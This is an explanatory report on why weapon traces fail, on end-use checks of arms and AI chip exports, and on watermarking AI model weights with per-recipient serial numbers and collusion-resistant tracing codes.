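The command in Afghanistan introduced serial-number tracking and regular stocktakes in June 2008. But by 2014, auditors had found missing or duplicate information for 203,888 of the 474,823 serial numbers in an oversight database, or 43 per cent, The Washington Times (2014) reported. They found 50,304 serial numbers with no shipping or receiving date and 24,520 that appeared more than once, so an investigator who looked up a duplicated number could have traced the wrong gun.

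### Records that expire before the weapon does

Other records are eventually lost. In 30 per cent of the traces Conflict Armament Research (CAR) attempted, the holder had destroyed or discarded the records or reported that they had expired, or the state or company that kept them no longer existed. Weapons often outlast the period for which their records must be kept. Of 2,578 recovered weapons for which CAR established a date of manufacture, 71 per cent were older than the International Tracing Instrument's 20-year minimum for keeping export records, and 64 per cent were older than its 30-year minimum for manufacturing records. The Arms Trade Treaty's ten-year minimum would cover even fewer.

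If every state and company had deleted its files as soon as it was allowed to, nearly two-thirds of those weapons would have been untraceable from the factory onwards. CAR encountered missing records much less often than that. Many holders probably keep records longer than required, and CAR probably tends to send requests about newer weapons. Digital records take up almost no space, so there is now little technical reason to delete them, and CAR recommends keeping them indefinitely. Full archives can also provide information that investigators didn't request. Replies to CAR's requests included documents on the transfer of another 162 million items.

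Incomplete records can still support a partial trace, as they did for one of two Belgian FAL rifles that Kurdish forces captured in the Syrian city of Kobane. Belgium matched its serial number to an order from October 1979 that the manufacturer had shipped to Pakistan. The Belgian administration had accidentally destroyed its own export records for 1975 to 1979, so the match presumably relied on the manufacturer's files. Pakistan confirmed that the rifle had arrived but could not say where it went next, which left the 35 years before its recovery unexplained.

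The cartridges in the rifle suggested part of its history that the records could not show. Some were Pakistani and some Belgian. Investigators had seen both kinds in Libya, and other shipments had gone from there to Syria, so CAR treats the cartridges as an indication that the rifle came by the same route. They aren't proof, because anyone can load a rifle with old ammunition from elsewhere.

### Marks that are missing, shared or false

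Some items cannot be traced because nothing on them identifies a particular shipment. This is often true of small-calibre cartridges, which made up almost 93 per cent of the ammunition that CAR documented from Islamic State. Manufacturers generally print the lot number on the box and seldom on the cartridge. Without the box, investigators can often still read the factory and year on the base of the cartridge, but they can't match it to a sale.

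Even a lot number may not show where a weapon was diverted from if several parties held the same lot. CAR found Yugoslav-made M79 anti-tank rockets in Syria and Iraq, and asked six of the states that emerged from Yugoslavia about them. Only Slovenia formally recognised any of the lot numbers. It had sent rockets from eight of the lots to a Slovak company for destruction in 2005, and Slovakia confirmed that the company had disposed of everything it received. Yet Islamic State had rockets with those lot numbers. The Yugoslav army's successors had probably divided up the lots, and the captured rockets came from a share other than Slovenia's.

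Sometimes people remove the evidence on purpose. CAR found factory marks painted over or ground away, and rockets removed from their original boxes and sealed in plastic bags. Repacking can have innocent reasons, such as damaged packaging, and CAR did not claim to know the reason in this case. Counterfeits are a small part of the problem, at around two per cent of the weapons CAR traces.

Privately made guns, which people typically put together at home from parts or kits, are harder to trace. They may have no serial number, and there may be no manufacturer or dealer to ask. American police sent ATF 1,629 suspected examples in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. ATF attributes the increase to greater criminal use and to more police knowing that they could submit such guns. It also thinks the figures significantly understate the problem, because some of these guns have false or copied markings that officers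 mistake for real ones. The gun-control group Everytown (2026) puts the total for 2017 to 2023 at 92,702, or about 4 per cent of traced crime guns. The share is closer to 3 per cent of all the crime guns that police submitted over those years.

### Which cause matters most?

For weapons from war zones, refusal to cooperate is probably the largest cause of failure, followed by missing records and then by missing or false marks. Conflict Armament Research calls getting cooperation the greatest obstacle. Sixty per cent of its requests went unanswered, and it found records missing in 30 per cent of attempted traces. There is also no comprehensive mechanism for handling trace requests from conflicts (Small Arms Survey, 2009), so investigators usually have to approach each government or company separately.

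The ranking is rough because the causes overlap. A government that has lost its files may stay silent rather than admit it, and one that doesn't want to answer can say that the files have expired. The figures also understate the importance of marks. Investigators rarely send requests about items they can't identify, so most of these items never appear among the unanswered requests. If every loose cartridge counted as a failed trace, missing lot numbers would easily rank first.

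The order changes in the United States, where the law compels the licensed trade to answer. ATF failed to identify a purchaser for 439,716 of the 1.9 million crime guns that police submitted between 2017 and 2021, and recorded these reasons:

| Why the trace did not identify a purchaser | Guns | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Police gave incomplete or invalid details of the gun | 137,765 | 31% |
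| The dealer's record of the gun was missing | 95,395 | 22% |
| The gun was too old to trace or predated the 1968 marking law | 65,945 | 15% |
| The serial number was partial or obliterated | 48,601 | 11% |
| The gun had gone to a government body, police force or the military | 25,904 | 6% |
| Other | 66,106 | 15% |

Refusal isn't a separate category. Some of the dealer records counted as missing may be refusals, but a dealer who ignores ATF risks far more than a foreign ministry that ignores CAR. The most common failure is a mistake the police make before anyone searches for a record. A better photograph or a more careful description might have prevented many of these mistakes.

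The 25,904 guns that had gone to official bodies count as failures because they had no retail buyer, but ATF did identify the police force, agency or military service that had received them. For an investigator who wants to know where a weapon left authorised custody, that may be more useful than the name of a retail buyer.

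## Do end-use checks keep weapons where they were sent?

A trace begins after someone finds a weapon in the wrong hands. Exporting governments also try to prevent this by vetting buyers before a sale and sometimes visiting them afterwards to check that they still have the weapons. These end-use checks lead governments to reject some buyers, and inspectors have several times failed to find weapons they came to see. It is much harder to establish whether the prospect of a visit deters buyers from passing weapons on.

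### Promises, vetting and visits

A buyer who signs an end-user certificate usually promises to use the goods as declared and not to re-export them without the exporting state's consent. Germany requires more when it sells small arms outside the EU, NATO and four countries it treats like NATO members. According to the government's report to the Bundestag on arms exports in 2025, these buyers must also promise not to hand the weapons to another user in their own country without German consent. A state that buys new small arms generally has to destroy the old ones they replace, presumably to keep them off the market.

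Officials vet the buyer before they license an export, but they formally refuse few applications. In 2024 Switzerland approved 1,914 applications to export war materiel and refused one, according to *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025), a report by SECO, the economic affairs secretariat that licenses Swiss arms exports. Exporters can also ask SECO about a sale before they apply. It gave a negative answer to 6 of the 16 enquiries that year, partly because of the risk that the arms would reach an unwanted end user. The companies presumably dropped those sales, so the count of refused applications understates the effect of vetting.

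Vetting can't show what a buyer does after delivery. Diversion can follow a legal export, as it did with the Swiss grenades that reached Syria (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin 2020, *Post-shipment control measures*). Some governments therefore carry out post-shipment inspections, which are physical checks that the exporting state makes abroad on military goods whose transfer it authorised (Bromley, Héau and Maletta 2022, *Post-shipment on-site inspections*).

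Most European exporters require end-user certificates, but few later check whether the buyer complied, according to *Post-export controls* (Camello, 2021). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) counted at least eight states besides the United States that had carried out one or more inspections.

### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which dates from 1990, runs end-use checks on arms that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. A check can take place before licensing, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. Officials keep a watch list of about 295,000 names, and a match with an export application may prompt a check. In the 2025 financial year they reviewed 173,514 matches and started more than 390 checks in 82 countries. These figures come from *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*,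 the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the department's annual report.

The share of checks with an unfavourable result has stayed at around 30 per cent. The table combines the law firm's figures with those for 2022 in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern end-use monitoring report* and for 2024 in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. Officials do not always close a check in the year they start it.

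| Financial year | Checks started | Checks closed | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | More than a third |
| 2025 | More than 390 | More than 350 | 27% |

Officials can record an unfavourable result without finding any arms missing. The most common cause in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about the foreign party or considered it unreliable, and in 20 they could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods. In 9 they could not confirm that the party existed, and in 5 they found no secure storage. These add up to 118, but only about 95 results were unfavourable (27 per cent of 350), so some presumably had more than one cause. Officials probably found some of these problems before anything had left the United States.

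The regional figures are too erratic to rank regions by risk. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of unfavourable checks rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent in South and Central Asia and fell from 40 to 10 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. South and Central Asia accounted for only 4 per cent of the checks officials started in 2025, or about 16, so a few cases could produce a swing that large.

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. The most sensitive items, such as Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices, need "enhanced" monitoring. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD Should Analyze the Use of Barcode Scanners for Conducting Inventories* (2024), this means inspecting the security of storage sites and checking every item's serial number, once after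 delivery and then every year. Unlike Blue Lantern, which examines a small selection of deals, enhanced monitoring covers every item on the list. If it worked as intended, it would show how many items each country had lost.

### Ukraine's overdue inventories

This stocktake has been hardest to carry out in Ukraine, where American staff were supposed to make the first inventory within 90 days of an item's arrival. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that on 2 June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion (59 per cent) of the $1.699 billion of specially monitored equipment. The Pentagon's database of these items was also inaccurate.

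The announcement of the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) attributed the delays to a shortage of monitoring staff at the logistics hubs, security rules that restricted their movement inside Ukraine, and the lack of a procedure for enhanced monitoring in a war zone until December 2022. The soldiers who needed the missiles were at the front, where American inspectors could not go. The State Department had a similar problem with commercial sales. After the invasion of February 2022, it suspended routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine and relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions. It resumed a limited number of site visits in the 2023 financial year.

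Since 2022 the Pentagon has authorised Ukrainian forces, as well as its own staff, to record items with barcode scanners. After it issued new monitoring guidance in December 2022, overdue inventories fell by 27 per cent between February and June 2023, according to Army Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024), although the inspector general still saw "significant personnel limitations". Scanning by the recipient solves the problem of access but weakens the check, because the party under inspection now supplies much of the evidence.

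The inspector general returned to the subject twice in 2024. In June, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) examined how the Pentagon accounted for specially monitored items that Ukraine no longer had. This accounting is essential to a wartime inventory because nobody can scan a missile that has been fired or destroyed. The September advisory urged the Pentagon to analyse how well barcode scanners worked for inventories.

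An overdue inventory means only that nobody recorded the serial number in time. The missile may still be in a depot or a trench, or it may have been smuggled away. The inspector general wrote that it was "beyond the scope of our evaluation" to determine whether anyone had diverted the aid, according to The Independent's *US failed to track $1bn in arms shipments to Ukraine, watchdog says*. The Pentagon said there was no evidence of illicit diversion, according to AFP's *Pentagon inspector points to shortfall in Ukraine weapons tracking* (2024). This is only mildly reassuring, because inventories were overdue for more than half of the equipment by value, so the Pentagon could easily have missed some diversion.

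### Swiss and German inspections

Switzerland changed its rules after Swiss grenades turned up in Syria, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video*. Since November 2012 it has been able to make export licences conditional on a right of inspection. SECO had carried out 65 inspections in 40 countries by the end of 2024, including six that year, in Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India. By May 2026 the total was about 70 in 42 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*. Switzerland approves nearly 2,000 export applications a year, so these inspections can cover only a small part of the trade.

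Inspectors also depend on what the host is willing to show them. In Lebanon they could verify only 9 of the 40 assault rifles and sub-machine guns that Switzerland had exported in 2016, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland halts arms exports to Lebanon due to missing weapons*. The Swiss authorities did not know whether Lebanon had passed on the other 31 or had denied access to them for some other reason.

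A visit to India in November 2023 was also inconclusive. The inspectors could physically examine only a small proportion of the weapons and made several checks by video call, according to Keystone-SDA's *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024). SECO called the result "unsatisfactory". On a video call, an inspector can see a serial number but cannot look around the site, and has to trust the host about where the weapon is.

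Jordan did not fully cooperate either. In February 2025, inspectors verified just over a third of the materiel that Switzerland had sold it. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan refused to show them certain weapons and that they found "no trace" of others. The missing weapons are stronger evidence of diversion than the withheld ones, since an army may have other reasons to keep foreigners out of a depot. But poor records or an unreported loss could also explain the missing weapons.

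Germany introduced inspections in 2015 and began carrying them out in 2017. They apply to small arms, light weapons and certain other firearms sold outside the EU, NATO and equivalent countries, and the buyer must agree to them before Germany grants the licence. In 2025 German officials visited state recipients in Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil. Few exports qualify because Germany licenses few such sales. Officials also wait until the buyer has held the weapons for some time, since a visit just after delivery would reveal little about whether the buyer keeps them.

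In 2018, the Swiss Federal Audit Office questioned whether visits abroad were the best use of SECO's staff. It wanted SECO to shift effort towards audits of Swiss arms manufacturers, which it called a "strong risk-oriented control instrument". SECO can enter a Swiss factory at any time, without asking a foreign government. But the factory's books can only show where the weapons were supposed to go, so they would not have revealed the gaps in Jordan and Lebanon.

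Swiss inspections may become rarer. Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) reports that 54.3 per cent of voters approved looser export rules on 29 November 2026. Switzerland will now demand a promise not to re-export only where foreign policy, neutrality or security requires one, and Swissinfo notes that the country can't inspect a buyer that hasn't made the promise. Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) reports that supporters argued the reform would strengthen the Swiss arms industry, while critics feared it would make Swiss weapons easier for extremists and lawless states to obtain. A promise that protects against diversion also makes the product less attractive to buyers, and the Swiss government evidently decided that it was losing too much business.

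### Commerce Department checks and smuggled chips

The US Commerce Department checks "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for advanced AI chips and for most commercial exports of non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms. The bureau took over those firearms exports from the State Department, and they averaged more than $300 million a year between 2021 and 2023.

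In 2024 the bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad to cover the whole world. In a study of firearms exports, GAO recommended that Commerce fill staffing gaps in its end-use monitoring and address potentially conflicting duties.

Officers also need the host government's permission to visit a foreign company. In October 2022 the bureau introduced a penalty for delay. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List, which for many goods amounts to a ban. That December the bureau removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry helped it complete the checks.

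Smugglers have still moved AI chips in bulk. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Some went to China, where sales then required an American licence. False paperwork undermines an end-use visit because the officer starts from the declared buyer and address. If these are false, the officer may discover that the chips are missing but is unlikely to find out where they went.

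The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, which its *Annual Report to Congress* presents as an 18-fold increase. The total covers all kinds of goods and violations. It could have risen because companies broke the rules more often, the bureau caught more of them, or a few cases were very large, so it doesn't measure how much smuggling end-use checks prevent.

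### What happens to buyers who break their promises

Germany has the clearest rule on paper. If a state breaks its end-use promises or refuses an inspection it had agreed to, Germany in principle stops supplying it with weapons of war and closely related goods until that state puts the matter right. Refusing an inspection carries the same penalty as failing one, which removes an incentive to refuse.

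Switzerland decides case by case how to respond. It halted exports to Lebanon because it thought there was a high risk that the missing guns would end up in undesirable hands, though nobody had shown that they had. Lebanon was not among the 60 destinations of Swiss war materiel in 2024. After the inspection in Jordan, SECO wrote only that it would take the result into account when Jordan next wanted to buy. The Emirates, whose gift of grenades to Jordan had led to the inspection system, bought nearly 5 million francs' worth of Swiss war materiel in 2024, so they evidently did not lose access to Swiss arms permanently after being caught.

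Private companies are easier to punish. In July 2023, 645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition apparently reached Ukraine through a Polish company (Keystone-SDA, *645,000 rounds of Swiss sniper ammunition reached Ukraine*, 2024). Switzerland blacklisted the company, Swissinfo reported. It also began requiring a written declaration from private foreign recipients (The Swiss Times, *More caution when exporting weapons to a private company*, 2024).

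The State Department must investigate foreign governments' breaches of end-use terms and report them to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) concluded that the department should improve its investigations and reporting. A buyer that is also an important ally may reasonably doubt that it would lose its supplies over a breach. Conflict Armament Research documented in detail American and Saudi retransfers of weapons to Syria, and the exporters' mild response must have strengthened that doubt.

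### Do checks discourage diversion?

Checks could reduce diversion by helping governments refuse risky buyers, exposing breaches so that governments can cut off supplies, or discouraging buyers from breaking their promises. The evidence is best for refusals. After unfavourable Blue Lantern checks, the State Department has denied licences, returned applications without acting on them and removed particular parties from deals. Some of those buyers would surely have kept the goods where they belonged, so not every refusal prevented a diversion. But refusing companies whose existence can't be confirmed probably prevents some diversion.

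The inspections in Lebanon and Jordan show that visits can expose gaps, but much of the evidence of diversion comes from other sources. A reporter's photograph revealed the Swiss grenades in Syria. Russian customs data showed that three Swiss air pistols had reached a Moscow hunting shop through an Indian company, in breach of an arms embargo. In both cases the evidence came from the country where the goods turned up, whereas an inspector at the intended destination can establish only that they are missing.

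There is much less evidence on whether checks deter diversion. Camello writes that inspections can act as a deterrent, which is plausible, but the cases here don't test this well. Lebanon passed Swiss inspections in 2013 and 2015, then couldn't or wouldn't produce most of the guns it bought in 2016. The earlier inspections didn't guarantee compliance, but Lebanon might have passed on more weapons, or done so sooner, if it had never expected inspectors. The Chinese companies provide better evidence that pressure can change conduct, because the checks went ahead within weeks of the new penalty for delay. But the change was in their willingness to admit inspectors, and they may already have been complying with the end-use terms.

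The share of checks with unfavourable results can't show whether checks prevent diversion, because officials choose whom to check. European governments also concentrate their visits on the destinations and weapons they consider most at risk, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade. Suppose buyers divert 200 of 10,000 deliveries, or 2 per cent. If officials check the 300 that look riskiest and find 60 diverted deliveries, 20 per cent of their checks reveal diversion, ten times the true rate. If they choose better the next year and find 90 in the same number of checks, the share rises to 30 per cent even though buyers diverted no more than before.

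Improvements are hard to interpret for the same reason. The law firm's title described the 2025 Blue Lantern results as "compliance improvements", and the share of checks with unfavourable results fell from more than a third to 27 per cent. Buyers may have behaved better, but officials may also have picked less risky deals when they increased the number of checks by a third. Refusals to cooperate rose from 32 to 55.

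To estimate a diversion rate, a government would have to choose some of its checks at random, as GAO did when it sampled weapons records in Afghanistan. To measure deterrence, it would also have to compare buyers who expected inspections with similar buyers who didn't. Both would require inspecting some buyers that nobody suspects, but an agency with a dozen officers, or one that makes six visits a year, understandably prefers to inspect suspicious buyers.

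## Can every copy of a model be given its own serial number?

A copy of a model has no serial number unless the developer adds one. Researchers showed in 2017 how to write a secret number into a neural network's weights. By 2026 they could make differently marked copies for 10,000 recipients without retraining the model for each one. At least one company, Mistral, has marked copies in practice. It described the model that a customer's employee leaked as watermarked.

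Reading such a mark from an intact file is now fairly easy, but protecting it against recipients who combine their copies is harder.

### Writing a number into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first weight watermark. The owner keeps a secret table of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the watermark and one column for each weight that carries it. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each of these weights by the matching number in that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

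Suppose the weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying them by a row of 1, −1 and 2 and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the first bit is 1. A row of −1, 1 and 1 gives −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.6, so the second bit is 0. In an unmarked model, the totals fall on either side of zero by chance. The owner writes a mark by shifting the weights until every total has the sign that matches its bit.

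Uchida and colleagues did this during training. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, E₀. They added a second penalty, E_R, which is large when a bit's total has the wrong sign and shrinks as the total moves to the correct side of zero. Training then reduces E = E₀ + λE_R, where λ controls how much the mark counts relative to the task. This works because a network has more weights than it needs, so many settings of the weights perform about equally well, and the extra penalty steers training towards one that also contains the mark.

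In a small image classifier, a 256-bit mark made no noticeable difference to performance. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test images and the unmarked one 8.04 per cent. Writing the mark into a finished network without regard to its task raised the error rate to at least 10.57 per cent before every bit was correct. Uchida and colleagues found no wrong bits in the mark after further training, or after they deleted 65 per cent of the marked layer's weights. But a second mark written over the first damaged it, especially in the smallest layer they tested.

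### Spreading the mark and correcting errors

Uchida's random table spreads each bit over all the chosen weights, a technique called spread-spectrum marking. When the researchers instead stored each bit in a single weight, many weights became unusually large, which could alert somebody looking for a mark. Spreading a bit thinly avoids this. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The owner uses a secret key to choose some weights and assign each one a random plus or minus sign.
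2. To write a 1, the owner moves every chosen weight slightly in the direction of its sign. To write a 0, the owner moves them all the opposite way.
3. To read the bit, the owner multiplies each weight by its sign and adds up the results.

Suppose the owner stores one bit in 10,000 weights by moving each up or down by 6 per cent of the weights' standard deviation, following a secret key of plus and minus signs. Someone without the key would see only slightly different numbers. When the owner reads the bit with the key, the shifts all count in the same direction and add up to 600 standard deviations. The original values of the weights are unrelated to the signs, so they mostly cancel out and leave a random contribution of around 100. The signal is therefore six times the typical noise, and the owner would misread the bit about once in a billion attempts.

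Further training and rounding add more noise, which can flip some bits. An error-correcting code adds check bits, calculated from the message, so that any two valid messages differ in many places. The reader then picks the valid message closest to the bits recovered. The simplest such code writes every bit three times and takes a majority vote, so that 101 counts as 1. The widely used BCH codes can correct several errors anywhere in a long message with far fewer extra bits.

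### A mark that records the time and the server

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, combined spreading and error correction in what they call a forensic watermark. Its 128-bit payload records the exact time and the origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server. They wrote it into one layer of a small language model. To make the mark last, they changed the weights at right angles to the direction in which further training on a sample of text would push them. Writing the mark took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor once the weights and data were loaded. At that speed, a developer could plausibly write a new mark every time it put a copy on a server.

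Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens and found that fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong afterwards, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole payload. The result is encouraging but modest, since 1.2 million tokens is only about 900,000 words and a customer adapting a model might use far more. They did not test whether the mark would survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

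The reported error rate also needs checking against the code. Brown and colleagues used a 511-bit BCH code, with 447 bits for data and 64 check bits. At this length, correcting each additional error takes nine check bits, so the code is guaranteed to correct up to seven errors, or 1.4 per cent of the bits. At an error rate of 3 per cent, about 15 bits would be wrong and the decoder would nearly always fail.

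The numbers fit better if the researchers shortened the code, which is common when the message is small. The 128 payload bits and 64 check bits would then total 192 bits, and seven errors would be 3.6 per cent of the total. Even then the margin would be small, because if each bit had an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, about one reading in five would contain more than seven errors. The actual error rate was presumably well below 3 per cent in most of the tests. A developer could make the margin much safer by writing the same mark in three layers and taking a majority vote, which would reduce a 3 per cent error rate to about 0.3 per cent if errors in the layers were independent.

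### Marking a copy for each recipient

Uchida and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an owner could fine-tune a separately marked copy for each recipient. Few researchers took this up for language models at first. According to *LineageMark* (2026), a proposal for tracing contributions along a chain of derived models, recent weight watermarks mainly help a single owner recognise a model. Fine-tuning thousands of copies separately is also slow. Several newer methods do the heavy training once and then produce each mark with little computation.

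PPMoE, a method from Liu and colleagues, gives each recipient a number with 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols. The developer trains 64 small weight changes, one for every combination of position and symbol, so that they work together without interfering. To mark a copy, the developer takes the base model and adds the 16 changes that encode the recipient's number. The 64 changes are enough for more than four billion different numbers.

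To read the number from a leaked file, the developer subtracts the original weights and measures how much of each change remains. In intact copies, the changes that made up the number scored above 0.9998 on a scale where 1 means fully present, and the others scored about 0.0001. Liu and colleagues identified every recipient in ten trials with pools of 100 to 10,000. However, the mark can make a model less capable. Across four tests of ability, marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the base models' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8 to 49.9.

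Zhao and colleagues put the mark in the list of numbers a model uses to represent a particular word. Their server learns one secret response, then attaches it to a different trigger word in each recipient's copy. To trace a leak, the owner tries each recipient's trigger until one works, which is easy with 40 recipients but tedious with 10,000.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to produce the marks. The developer types a description containing a secret trigger and the desired response, such as a customer's ID. The network turns this into a set of weight changes in a single step, and the developer merges them into the model. In tests on models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, the marks succeeded for 96 to 100 per cent of 300 descriptions that the network had not seen before, depending on the model. Most marks also survived lower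 numerical precision and further training on two other datasets.

Success here means that a statistical test found the response to the trigger had become significantly more similar to the desired text, even if the model did not reproduce the ID exactly. That might be enough to recognise a marked model, but a developer needs the exact digits to tell customer 1047 from customer 1074. The developer can test each copy before delivery and make a new mark if the first one doesn't work. The main robustness tests by Chen and colleagues cover precision and further training, not collusion.

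### Forty partners and one leaked file

Suppose a developer sends copies of a model to 40 partners and marks each copy with a random 128-bit number. Its copy register lists each copy's number, the delivery date, the server that received the file and everyone who could read it. A year later, the model appears on a file-sharing site. The developer reads 128 bits from the leaked weights. They differ from partner 17's number in nine places and from every other partner's number in around 64, which is what unrelated random numbers would produce.

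The match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose the developer accepts any match with up to 16 wrong bits. Reading the mark from an unrelated model is like tossing 128 coins, and the chance that at least 112 of them agree with a given serial number is about 3 in 10¹⁹. With 40 serial numbers, the chance of a false match with any of them is about 1.3 in 10¹⁷. This assumes that unmarked weights behave like coin tosses, which the developer should check by trying to read marks from many unrelated models.

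A clerical mistake is much more likely. If one register entry in 1,000 names the wrong partner, the developer has about a one-in-1,000 chance of blaming the wrong partner, however long the mark is. Entries can also be missing. If staff never registered four of the 40 copies, and all the partners are equally likely to leak, a leaked copy has a 10 per cent chance of carrying a number that the developer can read but can't match to a partner.

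A payload like Brown and colleagues' reduces this risk because it identifies the server directly. But it can only record what the developer knew when writing the mark. If partner 17 later moved the file to another data centre or hired a contractor to maintain the server, only an updated register would show the change.

Even a complete register may leave many suspects. Suppose a developer gives copies to 40 partners, eight people at each partner can read the file, and the same five engineers at the developer prepared every copy. Before the trace, 325 people might have leaked the model. If the mark identifies partner 17's copy, 13 suspects remain, the eight people at that partner and the five engineers. To narrow the list further, the developer would need access logs, and it could use the time recorded in a forensic watermark to decide which logs to search first.

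Partner 17 could also reasonably object that the developer knows every secret number and can write any of them into any file, so a dishonest employee could frame a partner. Giving an outsider a sealed copy of the register before delivery would prevent the developer from reassigning numbers afterwards, but it wouldn't stop someone from writing partner 17's number into another copy. The partner would have good reason to ask who at the developer had access to the marking key.

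The developer's own copies need marks as well. Liu and colleagues assume that the unmarked base model stays secret. If a thief stole that model, the developer would find no recipient's number in it and would have to work out whether the thief had taken an unmarked copy or removed the mark from a marked one.

The developer could narrow the search by giving each server at a partner a different mark. But the partner could then compare its copies, and any difference between them could reveal where the marks are.

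### Recipients who combine their copies

Collusion is a more serious problem for marked model files than for guns with serial numbers, because colluders can combine two copies of a model into a third that works as well as either and carries neither number. The simplest way is to average the copies' weights. The colluders may all be one person. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) treats every copy as a separate "user", so a person who holds three copies counts as three colluders. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) points out that one participant in a shared training project could pose as two or more.

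Weight marks survive fairly well if the colluders only average their copies. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) describes a scheme that gives each recipient a secret direction at right angles to all the others and trains the weights to line up with it. When *c* recipients average their copies equally, each one's mark keeps about 1/√*c* of its full strength (71 per cent for two colluders, half for four), while an innocent recipient's mark should measure about zero. The owner can therefore identify every colluder, as long as their marks can be distinguished from the noise. This calculation assumes that the colluders average their copies in equal shares and don't tamper with the weights any further.

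An owner who doesn't know how the colluders will combine their copies needs a code that works against many strategies. Such codes rely on the "marking assumption", which is that colluders can find the positions where their serial numbers differ and put any symbol there, but can't change the positions where their numbers agree because they can't find them.

*Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example of an early design, the Boneh–Shaw code, for four recipients:

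| Recipient | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The owner secretly shuffles the nine positions, so nobody else can tell which positions belong to which block. Suppose recipients 2 and 4 collude. Their numbers agree in the first block, which must stay 000. They differ in the other six positions, but the colluders can't tell the second block from the third, so whatever they do should affect both about equally. If the leaked number has some ones in both the second and third blocks, the owner sees that ones first appear in the second block. Only recipient 2 has different symbols in the first and second blocks, so recipient 2 must have taken part.

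With only three digits in a block, the second and third blocks might differ by chance, leading the owner to wrongly accuse recipient 3. Longer blocks make this less likely but quickly become impractical. According to *PSUM* (2017), a study of tracing for shared media files, the length of a Boneh–Shaw code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling the number of colluders would make the code 16 times as long.

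### Tardos codes and the price of resisting collusion

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code whose length grows only with the square of the number of colluders. It uses chance to make some shared symbols much stronger evidence than others. In the version that Laarhoven and de Weger analyse, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. For each position, choose a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1.
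2. For each copy, set the position to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise to 0.
3. When a copy leaks, compare its symbols with those of every recipient. Add points where they match and subtract points where they don't, with large scores for rare symbols and small scores for common ones.
4. Accuse any recipient whose total exceeds a threshold.

For example, if *p* is 0.1, about one copy in ten has a 1 in that position. If the leaked copy has a 1 there, each recipient who also has a 1 gains 3 points, and each who has a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0, so their gains and losses across positions should roughly cancel out. The colluders score higher because they had to build the leaked number from their own symbols.

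These scores also explain why the code's length depends on the square of the number of colluders. In a long code, the combined score of *c* colluders rises by about 0.64 points per position, or about 0.64/*c* each if they share it equally. An innocent recipient's score drifts randomly, and its typical distance from zero grows only with the square root of the code's length. For a colluder's score to stand out, the length divided by *c* has to be larger than some multiple of the square root of the length, so the length has to grow with *c*².

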